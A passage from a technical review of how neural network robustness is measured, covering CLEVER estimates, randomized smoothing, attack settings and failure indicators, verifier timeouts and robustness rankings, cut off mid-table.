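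### From the steepest slope to a radius

If the margin is 1 and can fall by at most 2 per unit of distance, it can't reach zero before distance 0.5. A function's local Lipschitz constant is the greatest rate at which it changes within a region.

Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, turn this into a bound for any network. Take one wrong class j and let g(x) = F_y(x) − F_j(x). For a smooth network, the mean value theorem says that some point z on the line from x to x + δ satisfies

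g(x + δ) = g(x) + ∇g(z) · δ.

By Hölder's inequality, the last term can't be lower than −‖∇g(z)‖ · ‖δ‖, where the gradient's length uses the dual norm. As in CROWN's last step, this is the sum of the absolute values (ℓ1) for ℓ∞ changes and the straight-line length for ℓ2 changes. If L is the largest gradient norm within distance R of x, then no counterexample of class j is closer than

min( g(x) / L, R ).

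The cap is needed because L applies only within R. The smallest of these values over all wrong classes is a lower bound on the robustness radius. Weng and colleagues also prove the bound for ReLU networks, which are not differentiable everywhere.

In the two-input network, the gradient of the margin is (−2, 0) in the right quarter of the square, (−1, −1) in the top quarter, (−1, 1) in the bottom quarter and (0, 0) in the left quarter. Its ℓ1 norm is therefore 2 in the first three quarters and 0 in the left quarter. The bound is 1/2 = 0.5, which equals the true radius because the margin falls at the steepest rate all the way from the origin to the right-hand boundary. In a large network, the steepest slope may occur in only a small part of the region, and then the bound is well below the radius.

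### How CLEVER estimates the slope

Finding the largest gradient norm over a whole region is NP-hard. CLEVER, short for Cross Lipschitz Extreme Value for nEtwork Robustness, estimates it for each wrong class:

1. Draw 1,024 random points within distance R of the input, and compute the gradient norm of g at each.
2. Keep the largest norm in the batch.
3. Repeat this for 500 batches.
4. Fit a reverse Weibull distribution to the 500 maxima, and use its upper end as the estimate of L.
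5. Divide g(x) by the estimate, and cap the result at R.

The largest of the sampled norms can't exceed L and is usually below it, so Weng and colleagues use the fit to extrapolate. By a theorem of extreme-value theory, the maxima of large batches, suitably rescaled, can settle into only three families of distributions. In the reverse Weibull family, the chance that a batch maximum is at most y is

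exp( −((a − y)/b)^c ) for y below a, and 1 above it.

No maximum can exceed a, so the fitted a is the estimate of L.

This fit breaks down on the two-input network. A batch maximum is exactly 2 unless all 1,024 points land in the left quarter, which has a probability of 4⁻¹⁰²⁴. With 500 identical maxima there is no best fit, because the likelihood keeps growing as b shrinks towards zero. Taking the largest sampled norm would give the right answer. Weng and colleagues prove that the gradient norm takes only finitely many values in any ReLU network with one hidden layer. In larger networks it usually takes so many values that the maxima look continuous, and the reverse Weibull distribution passed a goodness-of-fit test for 93% to 100% of their images.

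But, as with RoMA, a good fit only describes the sampled points. If the steepest slopes occupy a billionth of the region, 512,000 samples will almost certainly miss them. The estimate of L will then be too low and the score too high, which is dangerous if people use the score as a lower bound.

An attack can expose such errors by finding a counterexample closer than the score. On Inception-v3, an ImageNet classifier, the Carlini-Wagner attack did this for 15% to 25% of the images under the ℓ2 norm, depending on the target class. On ResNet-50 and MobileNet it did so for at most 4%. Weng and colleagues describe the overestimates on Inception-v3 as fairly small. The error was larger on a small CIFAR-10 network, where the score for the second most probable class averaged 0.599 but the attack's changes averaged 0.262. Under the ℓ∞ norm, no attack on the three ImageNet networks found a counterexample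 closer than the score. The scores were far lower than the attacks' distances, for example 0.002 against 0.012 on ResNet-50 with a random target class.

CLEVER can also be slow. A batch took 5 seconds on ResNet-50, so 500 batches take about 42 minutes for one image and one wrong class. Weng and colleagues found that 50 or 100 batches usually gave nearly the same score, and suggest doubling the number until the score settles. A stable score can still be wrong if every batch misses the same steep region.

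### The dispute over gradient masking

Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, objected that "an estimate of a bound is not a bound", and constructed a case where the estimate fails completely. In this case, a step in front of the network rounds every input number up to the next multiple of 1/255. The network behaves almost as before, but its output is flat between jumps, so the gradient is zero at practically every random point.

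With this rounding step, the radius of the two-input network is 127/255, or about 0.498. Every slope that CLEVER samples is zero, so it returns its cap R. In Weng and colleagues' experiments R was 5, which is about ten times the true radius.

The theorem doesn't apply to functions with jumps, so Goodfellow replaces each jump with a steep ramp. If the ramps take up one part in 100 million of each step, L is 200 million and the theorem gives a correct but useless lower bound of 5 × 10⁻⁹. There is at most about a 1% chance that any of CLEVER's 512,000 samples lands on a ramp, and if none does, the score is still 5.

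This can happen even without a deliberately added staircase, because computers round all numbers and a sigmoid deep in a network can saturate until its gradient rounds to zero. Goodfellow worried mainly that CLEVER gives no warning in such cases, so a user with a good score can't tell whether the network is robust or the method has failed.

Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *On Extensions of CLEVER*, replied that CLEVER is meant for people who know how their network works. They compute gradients from the scores before the final softmax to avoid saturation in the softmax, and they sample widely enough to get outside small flat regions. When rounding produces a staircase, they recommend BPDA, which attackers also use. Here it means ignoring the rounding in the backward pass.

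They tested the repair on a 121-layer ImageNet network, using two input steps that mask gradients. With either step, the average scores fell a little instead of rising to the cap. For the second most probable class, the average ℓ2 score was 0.142 without either step, 0.102 after reducing the colour depth to 3 bits and 0.115 after JPEG compression.

The reply works for masking that the user knows about, but not for masking that nobody has noticed. Goodfellow had already allowed that an informed user might get reasonable estimates. Taking gradients before the softmax also doesn't help with saturated units in hidden layers. Even on the rounded two-input network, where BPDA works well, the repaired score is about 0.5, slightly above the radius of 0.498, so it isn't a lower bound.

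Researchers now largely agree on this view. *LipBaB* (2021) classifies CLEVER as a heuristic. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), a review of the field, describes such estimates as scalable and often tight, but lacking a formal certificate, which is a guarantee that the prediction can't change within a stated distance of the input.

### Slopes with a proof

A verifier can calculate an upper bound on L instead of estimating it from samples. Fast-Lip, one of the methods in the review, treats every unstable ReLU as possibly on or off and bounds each entry of the gradient separately. On the two-input network, the first entry lies between −2 and 0 and the second between −1 and 1. The ℓ1 norm is therefore at most 3, which proves robustness for every ε below 1/3. CROWN proves robustness over the same range.

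The loss comes from bounding the entries separately, since no point has a first entry of −2 and a second entry of 1 or −1. Exact methods avoid this loss and return L = 2. *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU Networks* (2020) computes L with a mixed-integer program, and stopping the solver early still gives a valid upper bound. LipBaB uses branch and bound and covers more norms. Both become slow on large networks, for the same reasons as other exact verifiers.

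Researchers have recently been looking for bounds that are both valid and fast to compute. *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (2025) computes proved upper bounds for input regions of different sizes. These bounds tracked the success rate of a PGD attack at similar distances, on both an ordinarily trained network and a robustly trained one. When such a method is fast enough, it is a better choice than CLEVER for anyone who needs a lower bound on the radius.

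### Randomized smoothing

Proving something about a large network is hard because its decision boundaries can have almost any shape. Randomized smoothing avoids this problem by building a second, smoothed classifier from the network. Given an input x, the smoothed classifier returns the class that the network predicts most often when Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ is added to x.

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved how far its prediction extends. If the network returns class A on the noisy copies with probability p, and p is above ½, then the smoothed classifier returns A everywhere within an ℓ2 distance of

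R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p).

Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ, so it converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. For p = 0.9 the radius is 1.28σ, and for p = 0.99 it is 2.33σ.

A change δ to the input moves the centre of the noise from x to x + δ. The smoothed prediction stays at A if the network returns A with probability above 1/2 after the move. We know only that this probability was p before the move. Cohen and colleagues therefore consider all networks that return A with probability p before the move, and look for the one least likely to return A after it.

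Such a network should make its errors at points that the move has made much more likely. The farther a point lies in the direction of δ, the more its likelihood rises, while its position at right angles to δ makes no difference. The worst network therefore has a flat boundary perpendicular to δ, with class A on the near side. (The formal argument resembles the Neyman-Pearson lemma from statistics.) After the move, this network returns A with probability

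Φ( Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ ),

which is above ½ exactly when ‖δ‖ is less than σ · Φ⁻¹(p). Every other network with the same p does at least as well, whatever its architecture. The worst network does fail just beyond R, so nobody can prove a larger radius from p alone. Earlier proofs for smoothing gave smaller radii. *Position* (2025), a critical paper on certified robustness, still describes the line of work that includes Cohen and colleagues' bound as the best performing.

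The certificate applies to the smoothed classifier, not the original network. In the two-input network with σ = 0.3, noise around the origin causes an error 5.5% of the time, so R is 0.480. The smoothed classifier's true ℓ2 radius is about 0.489, and the original network's is 0.5. If the original network also had a microscopic patch of wrong answers at distance 0.01 from the origin, its radius would drop to 0.01, but p would hardly change and R would still be 0.480.

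So smoothing doesn't measure the local robustness of an existing network. To benefit from the certificate, people have to predict with the smoothed classifier, which means running the network on many noisy copies of every input. They usually have to retrain the network on noisy images too. The theorem holds without retraining, but *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports that certified accuracy then drops sharply, because the network's predictions on noisy copies vary too much.

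The proof also assumes that the noise distribution is the same at x and at x + δ. Some later methods choose the noise separately for each input, and *Towards Strong Certified Defense with Universal Asymmetric Randomization* (2025) warns that this may make the certificate unsound. Rounding errors can also invalidate the certificate.

### The sample count limits the radius

Cohen and colleagues estimate p by sampling. Their program first uses 100 noisy copies to guess the most common class. It then draws 100,000 fresh copies and computes a binomial lower limit on the probability of that class. If the limit is above ½, the program puts it into the formula and returns the class and a radius; otherwise it abstains. With an error rate of α = 0.001, the probability that a run returns too large a radius is at most 1 in 1,000 for any input.

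The radius is largest when all n copies get the same class. The lower limit on p is then α^(1/n), and the radius is σ · Φ⁻¹(α^(1/n)). With α = 0.001, this maximum is about 2.46σ for 1,000 samples, 3.20σ for 10,000 and 3.81σ for 100,000. Reaching 4σ takes about 218,000 samples, and reaching 5σ takes about 24 million. The maximum applies even to a classifier that gives the same answer everywhere, whose true radius is infinite.

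This affects the choice of σ. The table gives the certified ℓ2 radius for the two-input network at the origin, with α = 0.001 and the expected number of failures among the samples.

| Noise level σ | If p were known exactly | 1,000 samples | 100,000 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.38 |
| 0.3 | 0.48 | 0.42 | 0.47 |
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.33 | 0.39 |

The lowest of the three noise levels would be best with unlimited samples, but it is the worst with 1,000 or 100,000 because almost every sample agrees, so the cap determines the radius.

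Higher noise also hides the content of an image. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues' best smoothed classifier for an ℓ2 radius of 0.5 used σ = 0.25. It classified 67% of the images correctly and had a certified accuracy of 49%. For a radius of 3, the best noise level was σ = 1, which gave 44% accuracy and 12% certified accuracy. Certification took 110 seconds per image. These were the first strong certificates for networks of that size, but the radii are small by ℓ∞ standards. Covering every ℓ∞ change of 1/255 on an ImageNet image requires an ℓ2 radius of about 1.5.

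### Cheaper certificates that hold on average

Much of the recent work tries to reduce the number of samples. One approach stops sampling early when more samples would change the radius little, and another uses fewer samples for easy images. *RRISE* (Park, Joe-Wong and colleagues, 2026) compared both with a fixed 10,000 passes per image on CIFAR-10. The two methods still used averages of 7,281 and 5,883 passes.

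RRISE needs only one pass per new image. Park and colleagues first run the usual noisy passes on the training images and record how often each class comes up. They then train a second network, the surrogate, to predict these shares from the image without noise. The surrogate sometimes overestimates p, so they measure its errors on held-out images and subtract a fixed offset from every later prediction. As with other conformal methods, the guarantee is that, with a stated probability, the reduced prediction for the next image is no higher than the true p, so the radius is valid.

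RRISE certified 70.26% of CIFAR-10 images at some positive radius, compared with 70.88% for ordinary smoothing with 10,000 samples, and the gap was at most 0.84 percentage points on all four datasets. However, the main comparison allows an error rate of 25%, whereas Cohen and colleagues used 0.1%. If all the permitted errors fell on the 70.26% of images that RRISE classified correctly and certified, more than a third of those radii would be too large. The method also has to serve at least 50,000 images, five times the size of the CIFAR-10 test set, before it saves any computation, so it suits a system in constant use better than a research evaluation.

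*Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) replaces the certificate with a confidence threshold. Its method, ProxC, adds noise to the input once and approves the prediction if the network's confidence is above the threshold. To set the threshold, ProxC runs full smoothing on a few hundred unlabelled images and chooses the lowest threshold that rarely approves the images smoothing can't certify. This guarantees that, on average, at most 5% of future inputs are both approved and given a prediction that an attacker has changed.

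The attacker may already have altered the input that ProxC receives, so the calibration has to use an error limit below 5%. With smoothing, the corrected limit for a radius r is Φ(Φ⁻¹(0.05) − r/σ). With σ = 0.5, this is 2.7% at r = 0.14, 0.4% at r = 0.5 and 0.08% at r = 0.75. The calibration rule counts one extra error as a precaution, so with 500 images the measured rate can't be lower than 1/501, or 0.2%, which is above the limit for r = 0.75. That would explain why Zargarbashi and colleagues report no ProxC result at that radius.

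For a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, the shares of images certified or approved, whether or not the predicted class was correct, were as follows.

| ℓ2 radius | Smoothing, 2,000 passes per image | ProxC, 51 passes per image |
|---|---|---|
| 0.14 | 70.06% | 56.11% |
| 0.25 | 64.91% | 46.29% |
| 0.50 | 54.65% | 29.01% |

ProxC uses 50 of its 51 passes to predict the class and one to decide whether to approve the prediction. It can also send the images it rejects to full smoothing. At r = 0.14, this raised the share to 72.35% but used 829 passes per image. The extra two points over smoothing alone come from predictions that ProxC approved but full smoothing would not have certified.

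An average guarantee can support a figure for a whole test set. If ProxC approves 56.11% of images and at most 5% are approvals that smoothing would refuse, then on average at least 51% of the images are robust at that radius. The guarantee can't show that a particular image is robust, because that image may be among the 5%. Zargarbashi and colleagues say that the error rate can exceed the limit in rare classes, and that the guarantee depends on future inputs resembling the calibration images. The guarantee is also an average over possible calibration sets, and in one of their tests, with a vision transformer at r = 0, the measured error rate was 5.79%.

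## How much do the user's settings change the result?

Every method described so far has settings that the user must choose. A badly tuned attack misses counterexamples, which makes the robustness estimate too high. A verifier with a short time limit leaves more inputs undecided, which lowers certified accuracy. Changing ε, the norm or the test images changes what is being measured, so two careful teams can rank the same two networks in opposite orders.

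### Steps, step size and restarts

Each ℓ∞ step of PGD changes every input value by at most the step size, so ten steps of 0.01 change it by at most 0.1, even if ε is 0.3. If the search starts at the original image, these settings cover only the region for ε = 0.1, but the user will report the result under ε = 0.3. A search from a random point may have to cross the whole region, so the number of steps times the step size should be at least 2ε.

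On the two-input network at ε = 0.6, a search with ten steps of 0.01 succeeds only if it starts close to a counterexample, so the success rate from a random start drops from 75% to 18.75%. About half of the successful starting points are already misclassified. The chance that five random starts all fail rises from about 0.1% to 35%.

Brendel, Rauber and colleagues (2019), in *Accurate, reliable and fast robustness evaluation*, measured the effect of such choices on the standard attacks of the time. They ran the Carlini-Wagner attack, PGD and an attack of their own on six networks, with eight settings and five repetitions per image, and kept the best result for each image. They then repeated the analysis with fewer choices:

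- With one setting instead of eight, each attack lost about 4% of its performance.
- With one setting and one repetition, the loss was 15% to 19%.
- With the same setting for all six networks, the Carlini-Wagner attack lost a further 16%.
- With a learning rate (its step size) ten times too large or too small, the Carlini-Wagner attack lost almost half its performance, and larger errors made it useless.

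A wrong step size hurt PGD less, but PGD still got much worse when the steps were too small. The paper's own attack got less than 15% worse even when its main setting was off by a factor of 100. So if the settings are roughly right, repeating the attack matters more than fine-tuning them.

How much the choice of attack changes the estimate also depends on the network. On an MNIST network trained on PGD attacks, the median ℓ2 change was 3.24 for the Carlini-Wagner attack, 1.59 for DDN and 1.15 for the new attack, even with each attack at its best settings. Carlini-Wagner alone would therefore have overestimated the median radius by a factor of at least 2.8. On a CIFAR-10 network trained the same way, the medians were 0.75, 0.73 and 0.72, respectively.

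### Six signs that an attack has failed

High robust accuracy can result from a robust network or a failed attack, and the record of the attack's search often shows which. *Indicators of Attack Failure* (Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues, 2021) defines six automatic checks on that record.

| Indicator | When it fires | Fix |
|---|---|---|
| Unavailable gradients | The gradient is zero, or computing it causes an error | Substitute a usable derivative (BPDA) |
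| Unstable predictions | The loss differs by at least 10% on average at 100 random points within ℓ2 distance 0.001 | Average over random draws (EOT) |
| Silent success | The search passed through a counterexample but returned another point | Keep the best point |
| Incomplete optimisation | The last ten steps account for at least 1% of the total improvement in the loss | Use more steps or larger ones |
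| Transfer failure | The result fools a simplified copy of the network but not the real one | Include every part of the defence in the search |
| Unconstrained failure | The attack fails even with no limit on ε | Change the loss |

On the two-input network, a search starting at (0, 0) triggers the first and last indicators, because the gradient there is zero and removing the limit doesn't help. A search that takes ten steps of 0.01 from (0.1, 0) triggers the fourth indicator, because the loss is still rising by 0.02 per step when the search ends.

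Pintor and colleagues recommend checking the first two indicators on a few inputs before running the full attack, since either problem would make the run pointless. The user then runs the attack, checks the other indicators, applies the fixes and repeats the attack on the affected inputs.

They tried this on seven published defences, with 100 test images for each. The table shows robust accuracy under the original attack, under APGD with each of two losses, and after the fixes.

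| Defence | Main fault in the original attack | Original | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, DLR | Fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive distillation | Saturated outputs left no usable gradient | 95% | 99% | 0% | 1% |
| k-winners-take-all | Very noisy loss | 67% | 35% | 28% | 9% |
| Random input transformations | Very noisy loss | 32% | 12% | 12% | 0% |
| Ensemble diversity | Only ten steps | 48% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
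| Detector of attacked inputs | Steps too small | 77% | 3% | 68% | 1% |
| JPEG compression | Search ignored the compression | 74% | 51% | 70% | 1% |
| Deep neural rejection | Steps too small, search trapped in the "reject" class | 75% | 2% | 20% | 3% |

The clearest measurement of a single setting's effect comes from the ensemble, where increasing the number of attack steps from 10 to 100 lowered robust accuracy from 48% to zero. The attack on the detector originally used the raw gradient instead of rescaling it to a fixed length, so tiny gradients produced tiny steps. Rescaling the gradient and increasing the number of steps from 50 to 100 lowered the detector's robust accuracy from 77% to 1%.

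Neither APGD loss is reliable alone. Cross-entropy fails completely on the distilled network and DLR fails on the detector, though the other loss works in each case. On the rejection defence, the class scores become almost equal far from the training data, so DLR divides by a number close to zero, which weakens the attack. The better of the two results is within two points of the fixed attack's result for four defences, but still 12 to 50 points too high for the other three, which need BPDA or EOT. APGD doesn't apply either of these by itself.

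These are extreme cases, because Pintor and colleagues mostly chose defences that other researchers had already broken. No indicator fired on two control networks, one trained normally and one trained on attacks. But the last indicator fired on all six more recent robust networks they checked, and they call those evaluations unreliable.

That seems too strong for five of the six networks, where the unlimited attack failed on two to five of the ten images tested. These failures show that the search can get stuck, but not that it misses counterexamples within 8/255, and later attacks have lowered the estimates for most robustly trained networks only slightly. There is much stronger evidence of a faulty test for the sixth network, which had an apparent robust accuracy of 90% and on which the unlimited attack failed for all ten images.

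### Time limits and timeouts

In the VNN-COMP competition, benchmark proposers also choose the time limits. Ladner and colleagues cap the total at six hours per benchmark, which allows six one-hour questions or 100 questions of 3.6 minutes each. A proposer who wants more test images therefore has to give the verifiers less time for each.

Kaulen, König and Hoos (2025), in *Dynamic Algorithm Termination for Branch-and-Bound-based Neural Network Verification*, ran three branch-and-bound verifiers on the same small MNIST network. Each verifier had 600 seconds for each of the same 960 correctly classified images and ran on the same kind of hardware. The last column assumes that every undecided run used the full 600 seconds.

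| Verifier | Settled | Undecided | GPU hours | Share of time spent on undecided images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 868 | 92 | 31.4 | 49% |
| VeriNet | 580 | 380 | 66.7 | 95% |
| Oval | 430 | 530 | 90.8 | 97% |

Depending on which one was used, the verifiers left from 10% to 55% of the images undecided. Their ranking also changes between networks. On a small convolutional network, Oval settled 958 of 980 images and VeriNet settled 931.

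VeriNet and Oval took about 20 seconds on average for the images they settled. Most of these successes must have come well before the time limit, so doubling it would probably have added few more.

Kaulen and colleagues use this pattern to save computation. Every ten seconds, a classifier examines the state of the search, including the current bounds and the number of branches, and stops the run if its confidence that the verifier won't finish in time exceeds 99%. This cut running time by 64% on average. On the MNIST network in the table, Oval still settled all 430 images, in 7.9 GPU hours instead of 90.8. The largest loss on any benchmark was 10 settled images out of 979. A stopped run counts as "unknown", so the shortcut can't produce a false proof. However, the classifier must first be trained on full-length runs on similar inputs, so the method saves time only on large test sets.

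Certified accuracy treats every timeout as a failure. Take the network from the certified-training benchmark that had 60.28% of its images certified and 14.33% timed out. There are three ways to count the timeouts:

| Treatment of timeouts | Share reported as robust |
|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 60.3% |
| Leave them out | 70.4% |
| Count them as robust | 74.6% |

The first and last figures are valid bounds on the true share. The middle one assumes that undecided images are as robust as the others, which is doubtful. Bosman, Berger and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness Distributions in Neural Network Verification*, attribute many of their timeouts to values of ε close to an image's radius, so the undecided images include many whose radius is close to ε.

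### Branching rules and solver settings

A verifier's branching rule can determine whether it finishes in time. At ε = 0.49, the two-input network is barely robust. Suppose a verifier splits the input square instead of the ReLUs, uses CROWN on each piece, and keeps halving the pieces it can't yet prove robust. It finishes with 7 pieces if it always halves the range of x1, but needs 54 if it always halves the range of x2.

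The margin is lowest along the whole right-hand edge of the square. Halving x1 isolates a thin strip along that edge, while halving x2 has to cut the edge into many short segments. With enough time for 20 pieces, the same verifier returns a proof if it halves x1 and "unknown" if it halves x2. Splitting the two ReLUs instead needs only three pieces.

The effect of solver settings also varies by input. In *Automated machine learning for neural network verification*, König (2025) tuned 62 parameters of Gurobi, the commercial solver used by two mixed-integer verifiers. One configuration was 500 times as fast as the default on one input but timed out on another that the default could solve. No single configuration gave a significant improvement on average.

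König therefore built small sets of configurations with different strengths and ran each set in parallel, stopping when any member found an answer. On two MNIST networks, this reduced the number of timeouts by factors of 1.14 to 2.81, depending on the network and verifier. On one network, the average processor time, counting all the parallel runs, also fell by factors of 4.7 and 10.3 for the two verifiers. The tuning took 192 hours, plus time for validation, so it makes sense only for someone with many similar questions to settle.

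Competition results include some expert tuning, because the developers of each tool supply its parameters. The α,β-CROWN team publishes a separate version for reproducing its competition results and recommends the main version for all other uses. Someone who runs a verifier on a new network with default settings should expect more timeouts than the competition tables show.

### How a ranking can reverse

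Suppose network A has a radius of 0.01 on half of its inputs and 0.05 on the other half, and network B has a radius of 0.03 on every input. At ε = 0.02, B is robust on all inputs and A is robust on half. At ε = 0.04, A is still robust on half and B on none. The average radius is 0.03 for both networks, so the average doesn't help a user choose between them.

Bosman and colleagues found a real case among twelve MNIST networks from the verification literature. They used up to 100 training images per network, counting only those the network classified correctly. The network names below are from the literature.

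| Network | Robust at ε = 0.012 | Robust at ε = 0.04 |
|---|---|---|
| net | 100% | 49% |
| relu_4_1024 | 93% | 66% |

A paper that reported only ε = 0.012, which is a common choice, would name the first network as the more robust.

Changing the norm can also reverse a robustness ranking. The two-input network has a radius of 0.5 under both ℓ∞ and ℓ2. A second classifier with margin 0.9 − x1 − x2 has an ℓ∞ radius of 0.45 and an ℓ2 radius of about 0.64, so it is less robust than the network under ℓ∞ but more robust under ℓ2.

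The result also depends on the amount and direction of random noise. In the tests by Zhang and colleagues, the ordinarily trained ResNet-18 was ahead of the attack-trained one under weak uniform noise but far behind under strong noise. Noise in x2 alone never harms the two-input network, but it can harm a copy with its two inputs swapped. In randomized smoothing, a low σ caps the certified radius, so certified accuracy is zero at large radii.

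In *Guiding the Comparison of Neural Network Local Robustness*, Bu and Sun (2023) studied whether the parameters that users set by hand affect comparisons of local robustness. They looked at changes such as Gaussian noise and ℓ∞ perturbations, and found that common assumptions behind existing comparisons don't always hold.

The choice of test images can favour one network over another. When Bosman and colleagues compared the radii of the same test images on different networks, the average rank correlation between two networks was only 0.39, and for net and relu_4_1024 it was 0.13. So removing the images that are easy to attack on one network makes that network look better without removing the other network's weakest images. Choosing images that a verifier can handle causes a similar bias, which is why Bosman and colleagues chose not to replace their unsolved images with easier ones.

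The result also depends on whether the percentages are calculated over all test images or only the correctly classified ones. A network with 76% accuracy that is robust on 90% of its correct predictions is both robust and correct on 68% of all images.

Settings also affect comparisons of training methods, because each method can trade accuracy on undisturbed images for certified accuracy. Kaulen and colleagues (2026) searched for the best available trade-offs for each method instead of choosing one configuration. They found that many published configurations were poorly tuned and that recent progress was smaller than reported, especially at large ε. No method was best everywhere. SABR and MTL-IBP both combine interval bounds with PGD attacks during training, but SABR generally did better where undisturbed accuracy was high, while MTL-IBP gave higher certified accuracy. If researchers tune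 their own method carefully and copy old figures for the others, part of the reported improvement may come from the tuning.

### Reporting every radius

One remedy is to estimate a radius for every test image and plot the share of images with a radius of at least ε against ε. Bosman and colleagues call the collection of radii a robustness distribution. If two networks' curves cross, their ranking depends on ε, and readers can see where it changes.

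They find each radius by a binary search over 200 values of ε from 0.001 to 0.399. Because a single query can take an hour, their search runs several at once and cancels any that another query's answer makes unnecessary. Running two at a time needed the fewest queries, about 12 per image on average. Running eight at a time finished soonest, but used more than twice as much processor time.

If some queries time out, Bosman and colleagues use the largest ε with a proof of robustness as the radius and record the gap to the smallest ε with a counterexample. This radius is a safe lower bound, but a shorter time limit moves the whole distribution of radii towards zero.

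The method worked well for the twelve ordinarily trained MNIST networks. Timeouts or other errors widened the gap in only 2.6% of cases. The distributions for training and test images did not differ significantly.

For eleven of the twelve networks, the radii were compatible with a log-normal distribution, meaning that their logarithms follow a bell curve. If this held in general, a modest sample of images would be enough to estimate the whole distribution. But a test on about 100 radii can easily miss a departure from the curve, and the fit failed on test images for all four attack-trained versions of two of these networks.

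Larger networks are a more serious obstacle. For the CIFAR-10 networks, between 19% and 62% of test images had no answer at any ε within the limits. On one attack-trained traffic-sign network, errors or timeouts widened the gap for every image, and the average gap was 0.048, or about 12/255. That is wider than the usual ε of 8/255, so such a distribution is too imprecise to decide a comparison at commonly used values of ε.

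### The robustness margin

A plot is awkward to put in a table or to use for automatic model selection. Kielhöfer, Bosman and colleagues, in *Robustness Margin*, therefore reduce the distribution to one number. The user chooses a permitted share of failures q, say 5%. If r is the radius of a randomly chosen, correctly classified input, the robustness margin is the value ε_q for which

P(r < ε_q) = q.

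With q = 0.05, 95% of such inputs have a radius of at least ε_q, which is a perturbation size unrelated to the score margin m(x). Kielhöfer and colleagues argue that people can choose an acceptable failure rate more easily than an ε, because quality control already uses such rates.

They give two ways to calculate a confidence interval for ε_q from n measured radii. One makes no assumption about the shape of the radii's distribution. It uses the fact that the number of measured radii below the true ε_q follows a binomial distribution with n draws and probability q. For n = 100 and q = 0.05, this number is between 2 and 10 with a probability of about 95%, so we can be about 95% confident that ε_q lies between the 2nd and the 11th smallest radii.

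The other estimator assumes that the radii are log-normal. Let μ and s be the mean and standard deviation of their logarithms. For q = 0.05, the natural estimate of the margin is exp(μ − 1.645·s), because 5% of a bell curve lies more than 1.645 standard deviations below its mean. The ends of the interval have the form

exp(μ − t·s/√n),

where t takes two values from a noncentral t distribution, which allows for the errors in both μ and s.

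Kielhöfer and colleagues tested both estimators on three MNIST networks, drawing samples of different sizes from a large set of radii. The log-normal estimator needed about 100 radii to reliably identify the more robust of two networks, and the other needed at least 200. With too little data, both usually produced a tie rather than the wrong ranking.

The exception was the assumption-free estimator with fewer than 20 radii, which often ranked one network above another when the two were equally robust. This happens because the whole interval is too high whenever all n radii are larger than the true ε_q. At q = 0.05, the chance of this is 0.95ⁿ, which is 36% for n = 20 and falls to the intended 2.5% only at n = 72. With fewer than 72 radii, the interval is therefore unreliable at this q.

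The log-normal estimator gave reasonable intervals even for the network whose radii had failed Bosman and colleagues' log-normal test. This is encouraging, but the test covered only three ordinarily trained MNIST networks. Many attack-trained networks, the kind people are most likely to want a robustness figure for, don't have log-normal radii.

The number of radii matters because each one takes hours to compute. In Bosman and colleagues' experiments, a radius took an average of about 3.5 hours of processor time with two parallel queries, so 100 radii would take about 350 hours per network. Kielhöfer and colleagues suggest trying incomplete verifiers to reduce the computing time. But an incomplete verifier gives only a lower bound on each radius, so a comparison of networks would partly measure how well the verifier suits each one.

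Rankings by robustness margin can also reverse, depending on q. For networks A and B above, A's margin rises from 0.01 at q = 0.05 to 0.05 at q = 0.6, while B's is 0.03 at both. Kielhöfer and colleagues acknowledge that rankings may change with q. In their results, net and relu_4_1024 tie at q = 0.05, although the two swapped places between ε = 0.012 and ε = 0.04, so anyone who saw only the tied margin couldn't tell that their ranking reverses with ε.

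## What happens when attack code is wrong or differs between libraries?

Implementations of APGD from different libraries may give very different results on the same network and images at the same ε. Sometimes only their default settings differ, and sometimes one of them has a bug. In AttackBench, the largest comparison of attack implementations, Cinà and colleagues tested 102 implementations of about 20 attacks, taken from six libraries and from the code of the attacks' inventors.

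### How AttackBench scores an attack

All 102 implementations ran on five CIFAR-10 networks, and 35 of them also ran on four ImageNet networks. That makes 650 experiments, although the paper gives the total as 815. Each attack kept its default settings wherever possible and could use at most 2,000 forward and backward passes per image.

A wrapper around the network enforces this cap by counting the passes, and it saves the best counterexample so far. Once the budget runs out, the wrapper returns correct predictions and zero gradients, so the attack's code keeps running but makes no further progress.

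The score compares each attack with all of them combined. For the combination, Cinà and colleagues take the smallest change that any attack found for each image. Let ρ be the network's accuracy on undisturbed images, and let ε₀ be the smallest ε at which the combination reduces accuracy to zero. Plot robust accuracy against ε from 0 to ε₀, and call the area under the curve A for the attack and A* for the combination. The score, called local optimality, is

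(ρ · ε₀ − A) / (ρ · ε₀ − A*).

An attack scores 100% if it matches the combination on every image, and zero if it finds no adversarial examples within ε₀. Its global optimality is its average score over several networks.

For example, the two-input network has ℓ∞ radii of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1 at (0, 0), (0.2, 0) and (0.4, 0). Suppose the combination finds exactly these distances, while one attack finds 0.6, 0.4 and 0.1. All three predictions are right, so ρ = 1, and ε₀ = 0.5. The combination leaves accuracy at 1 up to ε = 0.1, at 2/3 up to 0.3 and at 1/3 up to 0.5, so A* = 0.3. The single attack leaves it at 1 up to 0.1, at 2/3 up to 0.4 and at 1/3 up to 0.5, so A = 0.333. The attack's score is (0.5 − 0.333)/(0.5 − 0.3), or 83%.

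This number depends heavily on the most robust input. If we add the input (−3, 0), which has a radius of 2, and the attack estimates that radius exactly, ε₀ rises to 2 and the score rises to 96%, even though the attack's errors on the other three inputs haven't changed. The score is therefore good for ranking attacks on one network, but it doesn't measure how wrong the estimated radii are. It also can't detect counterexamples that every attack misses.

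### Same name, different defaults

The table gives some of the largest gaps in global optimality between versions of the same attack. The FMN figures are averages of the scores that Cinà and colleagues list for each network.

| Attack and test | Stronger version | Weaker version | Known difference |
|---|---|---|---|
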